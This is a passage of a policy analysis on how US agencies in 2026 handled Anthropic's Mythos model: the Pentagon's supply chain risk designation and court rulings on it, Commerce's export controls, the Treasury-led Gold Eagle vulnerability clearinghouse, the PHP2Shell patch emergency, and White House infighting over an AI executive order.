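Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and that Hegseth had gone beyond what the 2010 statute allows.

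Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government did not rebut this. The department's file did not mention any less intrusive measure that the department had considered.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The government's argument there depended less on secret tampering. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 act as requiring no bad motive. To "manipulate" a system could mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to decline to allow something. On that reading, a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product can be a supply chain risk, because the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C.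 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the act for "nefarious actors" who work by deception.

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the disagreement, since an American company in open negotiations is harder to fit under the first term. It does not explain the constitutional disagreement, in which Lin found illegal retaliation and the majority in Washington found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit.

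Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, because the definition also lists sabotaging a system and maliciously adding unwanted functions to it. The majority's best point is that a commander who loses a tool mid-operation faces the same problem whatever the supplier's motives. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, worries that ordinary license terms could now get any contractor excluded.

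Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely and reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has beaten the designation under one statute and remains subject to it under the other.

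### Why one action brought the lead and the other did not

| | Commerce's export controls | The Pentagon's designation |
|---|---|---|
| What the law could reach | Foreign access, if Commerce's reading is right | The department's own purchases, including through contractors |
| What it could not reach | Use by Americans | Other agencies' purchases; contractors' unrelated business |
| What happened in practice | Both models went offline worldwide | Agencies dropped Claude on Trump's instruction, then several sought Mythos |
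| Who could check it | Courts, on narrow grounds; no required review by other departments | Two courts; the 2010 statute also requires written findings and notice to Congress |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | In force under one statute in late November |
| Effect on the lead | Commerce became central for several weeks | Other offices took over most dealings with Anthropic |

Commerce's action was shorter than the Pentagon's but brought more influence, partly because Lutnick could restore the access he had taken away. Anthropic could get its models back online by satisfying Commerce, so its executives had to keep talking to him, and each exemption let him decide who got access. Hegseth could only exclude the company, and once he had done so, Anthropic had little to gain from the Pentagon and good reason to look for support elsewhere in the government.

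Lutnick's action also affected everyone who wanted to use the models, while the Pentagon's power mostly covered its own purchases. Control over those purchases matters less to a company with millions of other customers, although Anthropic told the court that the wider ban could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

White House support is the other likely explanation, and it is hard to separate from the legal one. Officials there praised Lutnick for solving a problem, but by April some of them saw Hegseth's quarrel as an obstacle to getting Mythos. If Trump had wanted the Pentagon to run AI policy in the spring, the limits of a procurement statute would probably not have stopped him from putting Hegseth in charge of the meetings. The president can also choose someone else to lead when a statute gives a secretary the power to act.

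### The case for acting this way, and against it

The best argument for using an existing power is that it is fast. Lutnick acted three days after Anthropic launched the models. Congress could not have passed a law in that time, and the voluntary framework was still seven weeks away. If the way around the safeguards was as serious as officials feared, waiting for a better process would have left it open to foreign intelligence services. It was also clear who had made the decision, which was not true of much of the government's work on AI.

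The legal scholars Jody Freeman and David Spence make a more general version of this argument in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014). They point out that Congress rarely updates its laws, so agencies have to adapt old ones to problems that nobody foresaw, and they argue that agencies do this better than courts would. One of their main examples is the use of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases. But the Environmental Protection Agency did that largely through published rules, after taking public comments, whereas Lutnick used a private letter.

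Defending the Pentagon's position, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security risk or bar contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

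The main objection in both cases is that Congress wrote these laws for something else. It passed the 2010 procurement statute because it feared attacks on military systems through a globalized technology industry. Commerce's letters had mostly dealt with shipments to particular foreign buyers. An official who uses a law beyond its original purpose may get a quick result, but companies cannot tell in advance what the law forbids. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statute to set the process, with clear rules and technical evidence.

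Commerce could move quickly partly because few other officials had to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler testified that the letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review and did not need one. As a result, nobody outside Commerce had to consider whether a worldwide restriction would take the models away from American cyber defenders, as it did for two weeks.

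Members of both parties complained at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a temporary control covering every model that has them. BIS's control list already has a category for new technologies of this kind. Publishing a control would take longer than sending a letter, and officials might have to reveal some of their concerns, but OpenAI and Google could see whether it applied to them.

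Companies also had to work out which department spoke for the government. On September 2 an Axios reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he said, adding that the company had done what the administration asked. The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Both statements were accurate, because each official was describing his own department's decision. In June, a defense contractor that also ran a power plant could have had Commerce's approval to use Mythos 5 while the Pentagon was telling it to keep Anthropic's products out of its military work.

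## Who protects critical infrastructure: Treasury or the cybersecurity agency

The operator of that power plant would have a similar problem if an AI model found a flaw in the plant's software. The Energy Department is responsible for helping protect the energy industry, and CISA coordinates protection across all industries. But since July, Treasury has formally led Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, although CISA runs much of the process for handling reported flaws.

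### Sixteen sectors

The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Private companies own much of it, and states and cities own much of the rest, so federal agencies mostly advise. Each sector has a sector risk management agency, which for finance is Treasury. Congress wrote these agencies' duties into the defense authorization act for 2021, and NSM-22 assigned each sector to an agency.

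| Agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, mainly through CISA | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors and materials |
| Homeland Security, with another agency | Government facilities; transportation |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Energy | Energy |
| Defense | Defense industry |
| Health and Human Services | Health care |
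| Environmental Protection Agency | Water |
| Agriculture, with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |

NSM-22 also makes CISA the national coordinator for all 16 sectors. A coordinator is needed partly because damage spreads between sectors, as when a power cut stops water pumps, and partly because some of the other agencies have few cybersecurity specialists. CISA can offer an operator scans, advice and warnings, but it generally cannot order a private company to fix anything. That power, where it exists, mostly belongs to industry regulators, such as the Transportation Security Administration for pipelines.

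Treasury was therefore responsible for one sector when it came to the clearinghouse. CISA was already responsible for information technology, the sector whose companies write most of the patches.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in an open-source library, a package of free code that programmers build into their products. A regional bank's website uses the library, and so does the software that lets a water utility's engineers log in from home. The bank and the utility may not know this, because few vendors document the open-source code in their products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

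The finder might be a researcher, an AI company or a team working for the clearinghouse. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use developers' closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. EO 14409 also directs the clearinghouse to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping teams from spending money searching the same code.

The finder then submits a report. Gold Eagle's software does the first check and removes duplicates, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). A report that qualifies opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure platform where finders, vendors and government analysts can discuss a flaw privately. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE, and CISA sponsors it (CISA, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*).

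From there the case can follow a routine that CISA used before Gold Eagle. Slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describe it. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, partly by searching the CVE catalog, a public numbered list of known flaws. The analyst puts the finder in touch with the vendor and asks the vendor to confirm the flaw. If necessary, a laboratory assesses how much damage the flaw could do.

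Next, somebody has to decide how urgent the case is. A flaw that lets strangers log in to a water utility should rank high, especially if attackers already know of it. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August, according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

The government's control mostly ends there. The library's maintainers write the patch, and every company whose product includes the library has to release its own update. The bank and the utility then have to install it. Mayer Brown (2026) divides the work the same way, with software companies developing patches and infrastructure operators installing them.

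### Where the process can fail

Gold Eagle most directly addresses the problem of duplicate reports. People who use similar models to search the same popular code will often find the same flaws, and each extra report takes up an analyst's or a volunteer maintainer's time. According to American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'*, AI tools were flooding the CVE catalog by May and drastically lowering the quality of its data.

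However, Gold Eagle can only remove duplicates among the reports it receives. Wiley Rein, a law firm, lists several other efforts that handle AI-found flaws, including work by the Linux Foundation and the industry group Open Secure AI Alliance. California announced its own program in August. If these programs do not share their findings, maintainers could still receive the same report from several places.

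Leaks are more dangerous because, until a confirmed flaw is patched, the people handling it know a working way into important software. A list of many such flaws would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Bringing in more companies would help get flaws fixed but would also give more people a chance to leak them.

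Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what the maintainers changed, and AI models make that faster. Every operator that has not installed the patch is therefore in more danger than before its release.

Many operators cannot install an update quickly. A utility may have to test it first or wait until the utility can safely shut equipment down, and some products are so old that nobody makes updates for them. Cairncross said in late September that getting models to infrastructure operators was "functioning well", but that the country also needed incentives to replace aging systems (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

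Gold Eagle cannot make operators patch faster. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had oversold it, but that it could help organizations choose what to patch first. That seems about right, since sorting reports is the part of the work the government can do itself.

### What the government set up

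*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal, described a new coordination group of AI developers and providers of essential services. This group is the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June, though news coverage in July made it look like a separate body. On August 14, CISA and Treasury released the report-sorting software, which is also called Gold Eagle. The name therefore covers both a partnership that Treasury manages and a tool that feeds cases into CISA's platform.

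Some early reports also described VINCE as new, although CISA had used it for years. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* called the clearinghouse "CISA with some extra bits".

The membership is not public. The White House announcement mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies but names none of them, and Cairncross would not say which open-source developers had joined. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part.

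Reports differ on who leads the clearinghouse. CyberScoop reported that Treasury would manage it with contributions from the others, while Wiley Rein wrote in September that Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. The announcement named no director, and SC Media noted that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations. The arrangement could change again, since the White House said in late November that it was reorganizing its structure for cybersecurity policy and operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

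The clearinghouse depends mainly on two existing statutes. One lets CISA collect information about flaws that affect critical infrastructure and Homeland Security set procedures for coordinating their disclosure.

The other is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency. A senior official said the act made Gold Eagle possible, The Record reported. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats, and it limits how regulators can use what they share. When companies share information with the federal government, they generally have to use a Homeland Security channel to be protected from lawsuits. Treasury could lead the clearinghouse, but companies had a legal reason to send their reports through the agency.

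The 2015 act was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein suggested that without it, the government could offer some protection through contracts with participants or through its own policies. These would probably reassure companies less than a statute, since neither would stop a customer from suing.

Companies were already worried about this in July. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He thought companies would hesitate most to report flaws that had no fix yet, which are the ones the clearinghouse most needs to know about early.

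It is hard to tell how many have reported anything, because there seem to be no public figures for the reports Gold Eagle has received, the flaws it has confirmed or the patches that followed.

### The argument over who should lead

The administration chose Treasury for the clearinghouse less than a year after proposing to give a similar job to Homeland Security. Its AI action plan of July 2025 called for a center, led by Homeland Security, to share information about AI threats across infrastructure sectors. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the security company HackerOne, saw the clearinghouse as mirroring that proposal, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

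At a House hearing the day after Trump signed the order, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked why CISA was not running the clearinghouse. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain. He added that he and Bessent talked all the time, and that combining the separate powers of Treasury and CISA worked better than leaving the job to Homeland Security alone.

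The point about financial gain is weak, because criminals seeking money also attack hospitals, schools and city governments, which are not financial institutions. Mullin was also defending an order the president had signed the day before, so he could hardly have criticized its choice of department. Combining the two departments' powers is a better argument, but that would also have worked with CISA in the lead and Treasury bringing in the banks.

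Bessent told a Senate committee that day that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that "the rest of industry can learn from them." Large banks could teach other companies a lot about testing their systems and ranking the flaws they find, but a bank with thousands of security staff is a poor model for a water utility that has none.

The most convincing argument for Treasury is that it could get people to act quickly, and the order allowed only 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The large banks trusted Treasury, which had been working with them on repairs since April. CISA was short of staff and had no confirmed director. Executives who might ignore a warning from CISA were more likely to answer a call from the treasury secretary.

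CISA's supporters can point out that Congress gave Homeland Security the job of coordinating the disclosure of security flaws. Congress also gave CISA a limited subpoena power in the defense authorization act for 2021. If CISA finds a vulnerable system on the internet that seems to belong to critical infrastructure but can't identify the owner, it can require an internet provider to name the customer so that CISA can send a warning. Because this power comes from a statute, EO 14409 could not transfer it to Treasury.

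CISA also has experience responding to widespread software flaws. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool used in a huge number of products. CISA, private companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software, and CISA kept a public list of vulnerable products. The Brennan Center argues that Treasury knows the threats to banking but lacks the expertise to lead the whole government's response to AI risks.

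Finance also needs a new clearinghouse less than any other sector. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee on December 1 that the Fed works "very closely" with the industry as it uses AI to find and patch flaws. She testified alongside Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Rural hospitals and local utilities don't get this kind of attention from examiners.

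In November, an intruder got into systems at Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which gave critics another argument. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the committee, said that an agency meant to catch financial criminals had become the victim of one. The breach is embarrassing for Treasury but is weak evidence of whether it can coordinate patches. The CIA and the FBI also had recent breaches, and in 2024 CISA had to take two of its systems offline after hackers got in.

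Democratic Senator Mark Warner instead objected that participation is voluntary. He told Bessent that this would put the banking system and national security at risk. Putting CISA in charge would not have solved that problem, because the agency could not have forced companies to take part either.

Who leads probably matters most when the clearinghouse ranks flaws. Maintainers might be able to fix only one of two flaws this week, one that threatens banks and one that threatens water utilities, and the order gives no criteria for choosing between them. Treasury staff would find the danger to banks easier to judge, while CISA's job includes comparing sectors. Having Treasury bring companies in and CISA rank the flaws would use the strengths of both, and it is fairly close to how the software already works.

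### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. In October its maintainers issued emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Both flaws were in PHP itself (NSA, 2026), so even carefully built websites were at risk. Gold Eagle's job includes coordinating patches for software that so many organizations depend on.

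Alarm spread on Tuesday, October 20, and the patches came out on Wednesday. Until then, website owners knew something was badly wrong but had no patch to install. Dozens of governments and businesses took sites offline that week.

CISA told organizations on October 21 to patch PHP immediately, though it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (Hale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). The NSA published its own advisory the same day, recommending that organizations list every system that relied on PHP and disconnect those they could not update. It said it was looking for attackers who might use the flaws.

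On the evening of October 26, CISA added both flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian agencies until Thursday to patch them (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). CISA had set the same three-day limit in June for the highest-risk flaws. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so the listing did not mean that anyone had broken in.

By October 29, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, alleged that Chinese hackers had used PHP2Shell and a second flaw to breach servers affiliated with the US government (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

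The public record does not show whether the clearinghouse played a part. Neither the NSA's advisory nor Greig's report on CISA's order mentions Gold Eagle or Treasury. But much of the clearinghouse's work would take place in private before a patch comes out, so it could have handled the original reports without leaving a public trace. The lack of any mention is therefore not evidence that it had no role, and is no basis for judging how well Treasury leads.

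The episode does show how little any federal agency could do about the last step, installing the patch. CISA's order covered civilian agencies, but most of the affected servers belonged to others. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 42 million PHP services online, and six days after the release just over 10 million of them had the patch. Many of the rest ran versions so old that their owners probably could not update them.

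The delay also began long before October. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). A faster reporting system alone would not have given the team more people to fix it.

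## How personal access and trust shape who leads

Treasury leads the clearinghouse because EO 14409 gave it that task, and officials argued over the order for weeks before Trump signed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came out of the process with a larger role than National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who on paper should have had the most influence. Cairncross was by law the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, and his office reportedly did much of the drafting. David Sacks, who had already left his White House job, helped stop the first signing with a phone call. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, whose post carries no legal power over cybersecurity, then revived the order.

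Most of the evidence about these events comes from officials who spoke anonymously, often about their rivals.

### Why rank is a poor guide

A coordinating office such as ONCD can call a meeting, circulate a draft and collect comments, but it cannot make a department agree. If the treasury secretary rejects the national cyber director's draft, the director has to take the dispute to the chief of staff or the president. Other officials know this, so they defer to the director only as far as they expect the president to back him.

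Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that even presidents have this problem, because their power is mostly the power to persuade. Other officials have their own jobs, supporters and legal duties, and they cooperate when they think it is in their interest. In one of his cases, the steel seizure of 1952, Truman wanted Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer, who was running the seized mills, to change wages in a way that would push both sides to settle. Sawyer was reluctant and delayed, and the courts stepped in before he acted. Neustadt's argument applies even more strongly to a cyber director, who has much less to bargain with than a president.

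Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, treats government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials who see different sides of a problem, partly because they hold different jobs. The outcome can be one that none of them initially wanted. Regular procedures, which Allison called "action channels", determine who takes part and at what stage. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this overstates the importance of bargaining. The president appoints most of the participants and decides whose calls to take, so on an issue he cares about, his own views should matter more than his officials' maneuvering.

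Even executive orders, which need only the president's signature, usually involve bargaining with agencies. *By Executive Order* (2021), Andrew Rudalevige's study of archival records on hundreds of orders, found that departments often proposed the order or wrote much of its text. The Office of Management and Budget normally sends a draft to the affected agencies, which object, ask for changes and sometimes block it. If EO 14409 followed this pattern, most of the bargaining should have happened before the text reached Trump. The bargaining over how to divide the work does seem to have happened by then, but the order was nearly dropped after the bargaining was supposed to be over.

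### The canceled signing

The order began as a response to Anthropic's Mythos model. By May, White House officials were describing rival camps to reporters. TechCentral.ie placed Wiles and Bessent in a middle group that wanted AI companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary, Emil Michael, were "AI hawks" who worried about misuse and about the technology reaching China. Sacks and others wanted as little regulation as possible.

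The Commerce Department and the Pentagon could have competed for the lead, but both mostly stayed out of the drafting. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* cites unnamed people who say Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played a minimal part, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. The Pentagon also played a secondary part, and Michael was more interested in getting early access for the military.

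The text they produced was mild. It let developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release, according to a copy that a source with knowledge of the negotiations gave to Gizmodo (*Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call it about as modest an intervention as the government could have put on paper, since most of it directed agencies to improve their own defenses.

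On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to the president between that night and Thursday morning. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on planes. One official said that Sacks had phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

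Sacks reportedly relayed a fear in the industry that voluntary review could become a licensing regime and help China catch up. Trump gave a similar reason in public, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

Semafor reports that Musk and the other callers also appealed to like-minded officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. The callers did not speak for the whole industry, since OpenAI supported the order, or for all of Trump's supporters. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had publicly urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory. Their appeal apparently influenced him less than a few private calls did.

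It is unclear how much difference Sacks made. One of Axios' sources said the delay was mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, Sacks may only have told the president what he already thought, and Krasner's objection to Allison holds up well. But Trump's staff had already invited the guests, so they must have believed they had his approval. Either they had misread him or he changed his mind overnight.

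### How Wiles revived the order

Wiles took charge of a group, including Bessent and Cairncross, that wanted to bring the order back. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months of 2026, directing the departments and agencies working on it. Axios wrote in June that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. The two descriptions can both be true, because she could settle disputes between departments without attending their technical meetings.

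Even if the departments had agreed, they would still have needed Trump's approval. "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes," an administration official told WIRED. Sacks was still posting on X that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

Executives at several of the largest AI companies then helped Wiles's group by telling officials that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the administration could not put off an order forever, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday, June 1, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough support from the industry and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order the same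 day.

Including Sacks was probably sensible, since he had helped stop the previous version without warning the people who wrote it. CyberScoop reported that he afterward publicly called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the May draft as nearly identical to the signed text. One difference is that the signed text adds the commerce secretary to the consultation list. The leaked draft already contained the clause on mandatory licensing, which Defense One had described as a late addition, and Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the draft's wording.

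Treasury also kept its lead on the clearinghouse, although an industry source had told Axios in May that it was unclear what "substantive expertise" the department had in the area. Sacks's access to Trump was therefore enough to delay the order and get developers better terms, but the division of work barely changed. The departments had presumably settled most of that during the drafting, as Rudalevige's research would suggest.

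Observers disagreed about who had won. WIRED called the signing a victory for Wiles. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS said the order's contents showed that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. Both readings are reasonable, since Wiles got an order and the people who wanted few rules could accept its terms.

### The dispute between Bessent and Cairncross

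Bessent and Cairncross wanted the same order, and both helped Wiles to revive it. They disagreed about which of them should be doing what.

Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on the risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to four people who spoke to Cai and colleagues in May, two of them administration officials. Bessent had another reason to want the order soon. Talks with China about a similar arrangement for advanced models were on hold until the administration settled its own policy, WIRED reported, and he was expected to play a leading part in the talks.

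Cairncross believed Treasury had become too involved. He had good grounds, since Congress had given his office the job of coordinating cybersecurity policy and the White House had initially chosen him to lead the response to Mythos. But his side is less well documented than Bessent's, because his office did not respond when Axios asked about the clash. A White House spokesperson said the two men were "working closely together".

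Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Cairncross was slow. Eight weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos and the signing, and Trump's change of mind accounts for nearly two of them. Coordinating departments also usually looks slow next to contacting people directly. Bessent could warn the heads of several banks in one meeting, while Cairncross had to get a text past departments that could each object to it. But Bessent was right that weeks mattered, since another developer's model had matched Mythos by early May.

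The dispute continued after the order and got worse in June because several officials were now dealing with the same company, Anthropic, after Commerce's export controls forced its new models offline. Amazon had taken its safety concerns to Bessent, and Cairncross held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders over the summer, Axios reported. By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible restrictions on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026).

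In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. After that Cairncross seemed increasingly sidelined, according to Chris Cameron and Dustin Volz in the New York Times (*Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*, 2026). Trump had already ruled out Bessent for the job in September.

### Cairncross's departure

Cairncross left on November 19, and within hours there were conflicting accounts of why. Two sources gave a favorable account to Axios, which first reported the news. They said he did not want to serve another two years and was leaving early enough for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January.

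Two White House officials then told Axios that Stephen Miller, who had replaced Wiles as chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out. One of them said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job" (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). A person close to the White House told Reuters that Trump had "fully supported firing" him (The Jerusalem Post, *White House cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump*). Cairncross declined to comment.

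The next day, Trump told reporters, "I didn't think that person was good enough," according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026). The remark is hard to reconcile with a purely amicable exit, though Cairncross may also have wanted to leave.

It is less clear who wanted him out, and why then. He had been an executive at the Republican National Committee and had little background in cybersecurity, but that does not explain the timing. The same was true when the Senate confirmed him in August 2025, and Democrats had questioned him about it then.

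The change of chief of staff fits the timing better. Cameron and Volz wrote that colleagues saw Cairncross as close to Wiles. A White House official told Politico that Miller began looking for a replacement at the start of his first week in the job, and an industry source said Miller was "cleaning house of all Susie's people". A senior administration official who considered Cairncross unqualified agreed about the timing: "As soon as Susie's departure was announced, his clock was ticking."

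There are two other possible causes. During the previous week, a series of technology failures had grounded flights nationwide, interrupted Microsoft's email service and disrupted an NSA network. Officials said none was a cyberattack, but the administration faced criticism for its response. Cameron and Volz reported that Cairncross made no public appearances while the administration tried to calm people down. However, a Reuters photograph shows him speaking at a technology conference in California on November 16, and that may have hurt him.

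The other possible cause is the dispute with Bessent. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, writes that Cairncross was once a close ally of the president but lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security. None of these accounts reports that Bessent asked for his removal. More likely, Cairncross had already lost support because of the dispute, and then lost the chief of staff who had protected him. The White House named an acting successor the same day, but that arrangement did not last.

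### Three explanations of Treasury's influence

The most popular explanation for Treasury's large role is Bessent's access to Trump and Wiles. Another is that Treasury was simply doing its legal duty to protect the financial sector. The agencies that should have led may also have been too weak to do so. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
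|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Bessent's role extends well beyond finance and depends on his standing with Trump and Wiles | Wiles took up his concerns; Amazon called him; the clearinghouse covers every sector | Cairncross was close to Wiles too; Lutnick took the lead in June after a period out of favor |
| Legal duty | Treasury leads on banks and stops there; departments with the same duty elsewhere have similar roles | The April meeting with bank chiefs | The clearinghouse; the minor parts of the health and water agencies |
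| Weakness elsewhere | Treasury fills gaps and gives way to strong agencies | CISA was short of staff and had no confirmed head; the NSA kept the key decision about models | Other departments could have filled the same gaps |

Legal duty is the weakest explanation for who leads. It explains why Bessent called the banks in April, but not why his role then grew far beyond finance, since his legal duty stayed the same.

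The order helps to separate the other two explanations, because Treasury gained most where the other agency was weak. Treasury got the clearinghouse, which many people had expected to go to a depleted CISA, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered and does not have to consult Treasury. If access had been all that mattered, Bessent should have done about equally well against every agency.

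Commerce's export controls support the same conclusion. Bessent had received Amazon's complaint and evidently had the president's trust, but the lead went to Lutnick, who had a statute he could act under.

Weakness in other departments does not explain why Treasury was the one that stepped in. Commerce had CAISI and the Pentagon had the NSA, so either would have been a more natural choice. Their absence had a lot to do with their secretaries' personal standing and choices, and not only with weakness in the departments. Lutnick was out of favor and already had access to the models, and Hegseth was in a public fight with Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" of the two.

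The comparison with Cairncross also shows that Wiles's trust was not enough. Cairncross and Bessent both had it in the spring, but Bessent also had a large department and the confidence of the banks. Access is probably the best explanation of how Treasury's role spread beyond finance, but it seems to have worked only where no stronger agency stood in the way. This judgment rests on a handful of decisions over three months, and it might have been different under another treasury secretary.

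Wiles's departure is a better test. If Bessent's influence depended on her, it should shrink under Miller even though the order has not changed. If it depended on CISA's weakness, it should last until CISA recovers. In early December, only a few weeks after she left, it was too soon to tell.

### Speed and accountability

Informal leadership can be fast. Bessent warned the banks about Mythos eight weeks before EO 14409 gave Treasury its new tasks. Wiles took 12 days to get from a canceled ceremony to a signed order.

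But a few calls had undone weeks of drafting just as quickly, in one night. A more regular process might have prevented that. Several AI executives told WIRED that their companies might not be ready to share models as early as 90 days before release. If the drafters had dealt with this objection before the White House sent invitations, Sacks would have had less to complain about.

When leadership depends on personal access, it is also harder to hold anyone responsible. Congress can ask Bessent to explain the clearinghouse. It would have more trouble questioning Wiles about why the order came back, because chiefs of staff do not need Senate confirmation and presidents have long resisted letting them testify. Sacks was a technology investor who advised the president from outside the staff. The Senate had confirmed Cairncross and could question him, but by the fall he had little influence over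 AI policy.

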